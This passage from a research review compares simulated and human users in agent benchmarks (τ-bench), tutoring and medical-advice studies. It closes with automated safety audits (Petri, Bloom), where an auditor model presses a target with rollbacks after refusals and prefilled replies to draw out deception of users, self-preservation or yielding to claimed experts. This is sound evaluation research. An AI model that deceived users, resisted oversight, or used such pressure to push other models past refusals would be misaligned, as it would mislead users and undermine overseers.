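where each factor is 0 or 1. No rater is necessary, but every task must have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and reworded instructions until they saw no ambiguity. The reward can still miss mistakes. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and pass.

τ-bench also measures consistency with *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for one task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 15/28, or 0.54. GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Some of that inconsistency comes from the simulated customer,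 which words its requests differently each time.

### τ²-bench and τ³-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the simulator does so by calling a function on a mock phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled all the tools itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

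They also corrected the older tasks, switched the simulator to GPT-4.1, and had two annotators look for the simulator's mistakes in each conversation.

| Tasks | Conversations | Any simulator error | Error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone functions, which limit what the simulated customer can do. The airline figure is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Yao and colleagues attributed only 2–4% of failed airline conversations to the simulator. GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of the airline tasks, so serious simulator errors in 13% of conversations would account for roughly 30% of its failures. The two papers used different simulators and checking procedures, but the simulated customer probably caused some of the agent's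 apparent failures.

Sierra, the company behind the series, released τ³-bench in March 2026. Sierra says the new version adds live voice conversations and tasks that require searching internal documents, and further corrects the existing tasks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks, including a new banking domain. The maintainers now mark the original version as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

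Scores cannot be compared across these versions, because the tasks and usually the simulated customer have changed. Even two τ²-bench scores may not be comparable. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer and a release with more than 75 corrected tasks. It also excluded crashed conversations from its scores, as long as at least 90% ran normally. If eight of 100 conversations crash and 60 succeed, the score is 65% under this rule instead of 60%. Anyone reporting a τ-bench score therefore needs to state the release, the simulator and its prompt, and the rule for crashes.

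### Success with people in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the simulator alone affects the score by keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changing only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of almost nine points could easily exceed the difference between two competing agents. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks in training.

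They then replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each task and chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Each participant read the customer's instructions for four of these tasks and chatted with the same agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

To compare the two kinds of customer, they adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

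calibration gap = 100 × Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If the agent succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones with simulated customers, but on 40% and 60% with people, the averages are equal but the gap is 20 points.

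| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Simulated success on the 18 tasks averages 50% by design, so the simulator overestimated US participants' success by only about five points overall. Most of the 15.1-point gap comes from errors that run in opposite directions at different difficulty levels and cancel out in the overall average.

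The difference between the two American groups is harder to dismiss because it remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The study recruited only Black speakers of the first dialect and only white speakers of the second, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a test with a single simulated customer would hide the 11-point difference in success rates, because it gives one rate for everyone.

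Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. Some of the human errors may come from the experiment itself, because participants can misread instructions that a real customer wouldn't have, such as which lamp to exchange. Paid role-players are therefore an imperfect check on simulated customers, though a better one than another language model.

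### How much of the gap is regression to the mean

The largest discrepancy was on the hardest tasks, which the agent failed in all five simulated runs but completed in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers underestimate agents on the most challenging tasks. But they used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success, so some tasks may be in the hardest group because of bad luck. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of five failures in a row. The agent would probably do better on such a task in new runs, even with the same simulator, which is called *regression to the mean*.

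If every true success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common among tasks, a task with s successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (s + 1)/7, which gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be.

| Result in five simulated runs | Expected in new simulated runs | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 successes | 57% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, luck explains nearly half of the apparent underestimate on the hardest tasks, but only three of the 21 points of overestimate on the moderately difficult ones. With three tasks at each level, the participants' results at both levels are about two standard deviations from the expected value, so neither is strong evidence that the simulator is faulty.

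The overall gap has the same problem. Even if people had behaved exactly like the simulator, regression to the mean alone would have produced a gap of about nine points under this assumption, more than half of the 15.1. (The figure would be lower if the agent solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never.)

Another result in the paper supports this reading. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulator with an instruction to use polite phrases sparingly, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. Under the same assumption, chance would move about 11 tasks even if the prompt had no effect, though they took the changes as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring simulated success with another would remove the problem. The difference in success between the two dialect groups does not depend on the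 sorting, because it comes from conversations with people.

### 31 simulators compared with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison that mostly avoids this problem. In three separate batches, 451 US participants worked through all 165 original τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and sorted the tasks by difficulty, using the agent's average success across all the simulators, so chance results from any one simulator have little effect on the difficulty levels.

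They also measured the gap between different batches of people, which was 8.1 points. The median simulator's gap was 12.3 points, and one simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human figure. A calibration gap therefore has to be compared with a human-human baseline, as does a judge model's agreement with raters. The earlier study reports no such baseline for its gap of 15.1.

Success rates still differed clearly. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, and most general-purpose models gave it a higher rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues describe these simulators as an "easy mode" and compare their behaviour with people's in four areas:

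| Area | Example measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Email addresses, order numbers and similar identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
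| Reaction to errors | Turns that switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, a human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered in full sentences and the conversation took three turns. An agent that cannot handle fragmentary replies would therefore score only slightly lower for it when tested with this simulator.

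Four of the simulators were models specially trained to behave like users or other human characters. The agent succeeded less than 63.6% of the time with each of them, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following the instructions. A lower success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulated customer is more realistic.

The agent's measured success rate with people may be too high. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role poorly. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it was more likely to reject confused or uncooperative participants, the agent's true success rate with people would be lower, and the simulated results would be further from it.

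### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100. For each behavioural measure, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's polite turns, this is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Averaging the measures in each area gives four scores, D1 to D4. The index is

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + O + E) / 6

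where O is 100 minus the calibration gap, and E is 100 minus the average error when the simulator rates the conversation in place of a human customer. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one batch with another.

The index is useful for showing that simulators do not talk like customers, but it is a poor guide for choosing a simulator to estimate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest calibration gap of all 31 simulators but an index of only 60.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest gap, 33.9 points, and a slightly higher index of 62.1. This can happen because four of the index's six components describe behaviour and only one measures the agent's success. Some of the behavioural measures are also crude. The measure of reactions to errors counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent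 has just made a mistake.

The behaviour was hard to fix by prompting. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues caution that one small experiment does not rule out a better prompt.

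### The automatic reward and customers' verdicts

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed the task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it scored as successes. Participants therefore reported success no more often when the agent passed τ-bench than when it failed.

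The reward still has some value, because a customer cannot see the database and may leave satisfied even though the agent refunded the wrong card. But the program may reject an outcome that the customer would reasonably accept, and some of the original tasks contain errors. Correct refusals further complicate the comparison. When company policy ruled out a request and the agent explained why, the program usually recorded a success, but the customer did not get what they wanted.

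The reward measures whether the company's records ended up as the task's designers intended, so it is weak evidence of customer satisfaction and would remain so if people replaced the simulated customers.

The simulator's ratings are no substitute for people's ratings either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more favourably than people did on most questions about the quality of the interaction, especially how human it seemed, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

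### Simulated users for tutoring and writing

The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from tasks other than customer service. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in simulated conversations and also served as the judge that rated the assistants.

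With a simple prompt, the simulated users were polite and wordy. In maths tutoring they wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a profile of each real user, which GPT-4o had extracted from that person's conversation. A profile could include what the person understood about the problem, how long their messages were and how they responded to suggestions. The best profiles reduced messages in tutoring to about 24 words and brought the assistants' ratings closer to people's:

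| Task | Rank correlation, simple prompt | Rank correlation, best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge model. Its ratings of the original human conversations correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

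These correlations are weaker evidence about leading models. Dou and colleagues computed them over 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. In document writing, people rated two small Phi-3 models lower than the other assistants, which they rated about the same. If a simulator put the six Phi-3 averages at the bottom and ordered the other 21 at random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.52. The simple prompt's 0.55 is barely higher. The profiles' 0.70 suggests some ability to distinguish the other assistants, but not enough to rank those of similar quality.

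### Why the studies disagree

SimulatorArena and the two τ-bench studies probably differ mostly because they measured different kinds of agreement with human results. SimulatorArena showed that simulated users can roughly reproduce the order of group averages, while the τ-bench studies showed that they do not reliably reproduce success rates. Both findings can hold for the same simulator. If simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the rank correlation with human results would be perfect, but every success rate would be wrong.

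The τ-bench studies did not test whether simulated customers rank agents in the same order as people do, because people talked to only one agent in each study. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the order of the simulators on the index stayed largely the same. But no people talked to that agent, so this is evidence about ranking simulators, not agents.

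How the conversations are scored also matters. A judge model rated the simulated conversations in SimulatorArena, while τ-bench checks a database and fails the whole task if one item is wrong. An impatient customer who leaves out a detail might lower a tutor's rating by a point in SimulatorArena but make an otherwise correct exchange fail in τ-bench. τ-bench scores could therefore be more sensitive to small differences in behaviour, although no study has applied both measures to the same conversations.

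The tasks may matter less than how the researchers prepared the simulator. Each profile in SimulatorArena came from the conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the simulator had information about how the person in it had behaved. The failed τ-bench prompt gave general advice about how customers talk. A fair test would take profiles from one group of customers and compare the simulated results with those of another group. Profiles also have limits, since the simulator followed the instructions about interaction style less closely as Dou and colleagues added detail.

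### Comparing agents under one frozen simulator

A company choosing between two agents can run both on the same release of the tasks, with the same simulator and prompt, and compare the results. It does not need to know their exact success rates with real customers. A simulator that is too helpful raises both agents' scores, but the comparison is still sound if it raises them about equally.

That condition can fail. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and agent B guesses them. With a simulator that supplies every detail in its first message, A might succeed on 76% of tasks and B on 78%. With customers who type three words at a time, A might succeed on 66% and B on 60%.

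Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. The evaluator can then report whether the simulator ranking holds with people. This check costs less than a full human evaluation but still needs a fairly large sample. With success rates near 60% and 200 human conversations per agent, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about five points, so the check would reliably confirm only a lead well above ten points. Those 400 conversations would cost $2,000 to $2,600 at SimulatorArena's prices.

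A frozen simulator also has to remain available. Seshadri and colleagues had considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their study, but Anthropic retired it in October 2025. An open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3.1 avoids this risk, because the evaluator can keep a copy.

Simulated customers also help developers find faults during development. If an agent changes the wrong order even though a cooperative customer has given it every detail, developers can fix that fault without recruiting anyone. A high score with simulated customers is much weaker evidence that the agent will cope with real ones, especially those who write in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

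## Medical advice tested on simulated patients and on members of the public

A patient with a headache may not realise that it matters how suddenly the pain began, and a chatbot may not ask. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the effect of such omissions in a randomised experiment led from Oxford. They then repeated the experiment with simulated patients, so the simulator can be compared directly with the people it replaces.

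### The experiment with people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. They revised each one until they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who had not seen these answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so readers had to work out which facts mattered.

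The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each played the patient in up to two scenarios. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. In each response, participants named the health service they thought the patient needed and listed all the conditions they considered relevant. The list counted as correct if at least one condition was in the key.

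When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the action and worse at naming conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant one. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

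### Two losses between the model and the answer

The transcripts show where the correct conditions disappeared.

| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

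On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models were given the whole scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 points less often than that. Of the three models, Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but the margins of error, about six points, are too wide to establish that the order really changed.

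To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

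Two other participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign. The paper presents this as a model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but the missing detail may explain the difference, although GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

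The second loss comes partly from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Shorter lists also have fewer chances to include a correct condition. If every suggestion had an independent 34% chance of being correct, a list of 2.21 would contain a correct condition about 60% of the time and a list of 1.33 about 42%. On this rough estimate, the shorter lists account for about half of the loss. The rest could come from people rejecting good suggestions, or from models failing to make clear which suggestion was most likely.

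### Exam questions as a predictor

Developers often cite scores on medical licensing questions as evidence that a model can give medical advice. Bean and colleagues therefore took 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection, choosing ones that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten scenarios. For each scenario and model, they compared the model's exam score with the success of the people who had used it.

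The exam scores were higher than people's results in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some of the lack of correlation may be noise, because the number of questions per scenario ranged from 40 for pneumonia to six for tinnitus, but noise would not explain why the exam scores were so much higher.

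*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes such gaps to tests that begin too late in the consultation. Exam questions present cases that someone has already put into clinical form, so they leave out the vague or misleading account a patient starts with. HealthBench uses prewritten messages, so it does not fully cover this stage either.

### The same experiment with simulated patients

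A simulated patient is meant to supply the missing conversation. Bean and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use everyday language and keep its messages reasonably short. They adapted the prompt from earlier research that they considered the state of the art. GPT-4o received the scenario and the two questions, chatted with one of the three models and then answered. Ten runs for each combination of scenario and model produced 300 conversations.

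| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients scored higher than people by at least 26 points on identifying conditions and 13 on choosing a course of action. People working with the models scored lower than the models did when given the scenarios directly. The simulated patients reproduced somewhat more than half of that drop on conditions but none of it on the course of action, where simulating the conversations gave roughly the same result as giving the models the scenarios directly.

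The simulated results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right action in either all ten runs or none of them.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether the simulated results at least predicted which scenarios people would find hard. They plotted human success rates against simulated success rates for the ten scenarios and fitted a line.

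| Model giving the advice | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slope would be 1 if simulated patients matched people exactly. The paper describes the slopes for the course of action as weakly predictive and those for conditions as showing no relationship.

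The first description may be too harsh, because a slope is not a correlation. Nearly all the simulated success rates for the course of action were 0% or 100%, so the slope is roughly the difference in human success rates between scenarios the simulated patients got right and those they got wrong. For GPT-4o that difference is 33 points. If human success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points across scenarios, this slope would correspond to a correlation of about 0.65. For the course of action, the simulated patients may therefore have given a fair indication of which scenarios people would handle badly, though the estimate is very uncertain with only ten scenarios per model. There is no sign that they did so for conditions.

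### Why a simulated patient leaves out too little

People and simulated patients started from the same text, so their results differed because of how they used it. Participants had to guess which of many details mattered. GPT-4o could name a relevant condition from the same scenarios 94.7% of the time, and telling it to act as though it had no medical knowledge does not remove that ability. As a simulated patient, it can still recognise that the sudden onset of a headache is important and include it in the first message. The same knowledge helps it choose between the suggestions at the end of the conversation.

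The prompt also gave the simulator no instruction to forget, misjudge or withhold anything. It discouraged only making things up and writing long messages. A simulator that followed this prompt perfectly would report the facts accurately in plain words, which many of the human participants did not do.

Other studies of simulated patients found similar faults. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little diversity as the most common problems. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human ones. The humans wrote 18 words per message on average, while the simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319. Longer messages can include details that a person would have left out.

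### Why too little variation matters

Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice whenever a patient mentions that a headache began suddenly, and the wrong advice otherwise. If 60% of people mention it, the chatbot succeeds 60% of the time. In a test with a simulated patient, the measured success rate will be 100% if the patient always mentions it and 0% if it never does. More runs will not bring either figure closer to 60%, because the simulated patient does the same thing each time.

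If the simulator never produces a patient who leaves out the crucial symptom, evaluators cannot see how the chatbot handles patients who do. They also cannot distinguish a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions from one that never asks any, which is the same problem that overly helpful simulated customers cause. A constant error in the average, such as a judge model's leniency, would be easier to fix because an evaluator could subtract it.

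Too little variation also makes the results look more precise than they are. The published margin of 5.6 points for the simulated patients' course of action is what 300 independent conversations would give. If the conversations for each combination of scenario and model all succeed or all fail, there are effectively only about 30 results, and the margin for predicting performance on new scenarios would be nearer 18 points.

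*The Average Patient* (2026) explains the lack of variation with an *information budget*. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is, and a choice between four equally likely options has two bits. For a simulated patient who fills in a questionnaire,

H(all answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer k | persona)

The persona is the text that tells the model whom to play. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model answers the same persona in different ways. A persona that names one of four levels of severity adds at most two bits of information. In the Oxford experiment, every run of a scenario used the same persona and prompt, so all variation between runs had to come from randomness in GPT-4o's wording, which was rarely enough to change the outcome.

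The paper tested this account on psychiatric questionnaires, including one that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". It compared 17 models with real respondents who had the same total score, so differences in severity could not explain the results. Across the questionnaires, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients. On the depression questionnaire, people with fairly high totals answered "not at all" to 10–15% of questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. A real patient might sleep badly and feel worthless but eat normally, while the simulated patients had almost every symptom to a middling degree.

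A poor simulator can make a good system look bad. An AI agent interviewed simulated patients to assess their depression. When the patients were given only an intended severity, the agent placed about a quarter of them in the intended range. When they were built from real people's symptom profiles, it placed about half in that range. An evaluator who tested only with the severity-based patients would have blamed the agent for errors that came largely from the simulator.

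Adding noise until the models' answers varied as much as people's was not enough to fix this, because the symptoms no longer occurred together in realistic patterns. Larger models, reasoning steps and different prompts all helped a little. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words worked better, and restored between half and two-thirds of the variation in interviews.

### Newer models, role-play and better simulators

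Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. They acknowledge that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models and members of the public yet, so the figures of 34.5% and 44.2% are not reliable estimates for current chatbots.

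Newer models could reduce the first loss by asking better questions. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), 11 models, including GPT-5.5, had to decide what a patient's message called for. Even with detailed prompting, they recognised on average only 33.5% of the cases in which they needed more information. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had models interview simulated psychiatric patients and scored how well they recovered the facts in the patients' records. GPT-5.5 scored 69%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30% and human experts scored 82%. Newer models therefore still seem to miss information, although these tests do not measure how often members of the public would volunteer it.

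Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object to the pessimistic results for a different reason, blaming the test format for the failures. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but it forced the chatbot to choose one of four options and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five newer models under similar restrictions and with messages written in a patient's style. Their objection does not apply to the Oxford experiment, in which participants could write whatever they liked and the models could ask anything. No members of the public took part in the newer test, so it provides no evidence about what people leave out.

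The loss may also depend on the user's knowledge. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which findings to report and which suggestions to believe, though the cases also differed.

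Another objection is that the Oxford participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, and could answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. But fear or confusion could make a real patient's account worse, so the direction of the error is unclear. The objection is weaker against the comparison with simulated patients, because the participants and the simulated patients played the same role from the same script.

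Some evidence also suggests that people are better than models at playing patients. *The Average Patient* used data from an experiment in which healthy students pretended to have suffered an injury in order to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" to questions about symptoms of trauma 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For models playing injured students, this ratio was at most 0.37. The human groups were small and filled in a questionnaire instead of holding a conversation, but the result suggests that role-play alone does not produce the uniformity of simulated patients.

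Studies with real patients would avoid the problem. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited people through the Google Health app who were about to see a clinician, and compared a structured assistant with a minimally prompted chatbot. Helping someone prepare for an appointment is safer than using a chatbot to decide whether they need an ambulance. For this reason, Bean and colleagues recommend testing systems on scenarios first, and under more realistic conditions only once they succeed on the scenarios.

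The simulated patients in the Oxford study came from a single model with a short prompt, and more elaborate simulators now exist. Several try to reproduce the omissions:

- Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, give simulated patients different personas. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adapts their simulator so that patients describe current symptoms less specifically. Fluent patients may offer their own diagnosis instead of details, and talkative ones may bury the gaps in irrelevant text.
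- The simulated users in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which generates training data, have a private record and disclose it over several turns. Their requests may leave out relevant facts or rest on a mistaken premise.
- In *VeriSim* (2026), the evaluator can adjust how poorly the patient communicates. Under this stress test, the score of Meditron-70B, a medical model, fell from 78.4 to 62.8.

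These designs address the right fault, but an evaluator who can set how much patients omit still has to know how much omission is realistic. Much of the evidence for such simulators comes from ratings. Human evaluators gave VeriSim's patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism, and clinicians gave *MentalHospital* 3.88 for fidelity. A rater who reads one transcript at a time can judge whether that patient is believable, but will not notice if all the patients omit the same things or omit nothing.

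A more demanding test is already possible because Bean and colleagues published their data. Researchers could run a new simulator on the same ten scenarios with the same three models, provided these remain available, and compare the results with the 1,800 human responses. A good simulator would have to match how often people succeed on each scenario, how often a relevant condition is mentioned in the conversation, and how often people then include it in their final answer. Its designers would need to tune it on some scenarios and test it on others.

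## Safety audits run by an auditor model in place of a human tester

Simulated customers and patients follow a script, but a safety tester has more freedom because a *behavioural audit* looks for bad conduct that may appear only under the right pressure. Suppose a tester suspects that an assistant drops sound objections when the user claims to be an expert. She writes a scenario to test this, such as a senior engineer who wants approval for a faulty code change. If the assistant objects, she responds, perhaps by mentioning a deadline or twenty years of experience. Afterwards she decides whether the assistant was giving in or just being polite if it said "it's your call".

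In an automated audit, people usually still supply the hypothesis. An *auditor model* builds the scenario, plays the user, and responds to the *target*, the model under test. A judge model then decides what counts as a finding.

### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short briefing like one for a human colleague, that describes the situation and usually the behaviour of interest. The auditor model then writes the target model's standing instructions, sends it messages as the user, and invents both tools, such as a file system or an email account, and their outputs. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply.

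The judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user, self-preservation and a catch-all for misaligned behaviour. It has to pick out quotations before it writes its summary, and Anthropic found that this made it invent fewer details.

In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 targets. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so every target had 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave. If 20 of the 111 seeds give a model a chance to deceive and it always does, it deceives in 18% of audits. Adding 70 seeds on other subjects lowers that to 11%, even though the model hasn't changed.

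In its 2025 report, Anthropic evaluated Petri's judge by comparing judge models with one another, not with human labels. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets as less misaligned than the other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10. Anthropic advises users to check the judge against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves.

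### Bloom

Petri explores widely, while its companion tool measures how often one known behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and explains how the behaviour shows itself.
2. *Ideation.* A model writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
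3. *Rollout.* A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing both the user and the tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. *Judgment.* A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues published rates for four behaviours in 16 models, based on three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour and model. Bloom's auditor cannot roll back a conversation, so a target that refuses ten times and gives in once doesn't count as giving in every time.

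They also checked the tool in several ways.

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models against human labels | 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours | Rank correlation of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Altered models against ordinary ones | 10 traits, 50 conversations per model, three repetitions | Clear separation on 9 traits |
| Same judge, same transcript | 50 transcripts per set, five scores each | Claude models almost never changed their scores, GPT-5 often did |
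| Same scenario, new conversation | 50 scenarios, five conversations each | Stable where the average score was very high or low, unstable in between |

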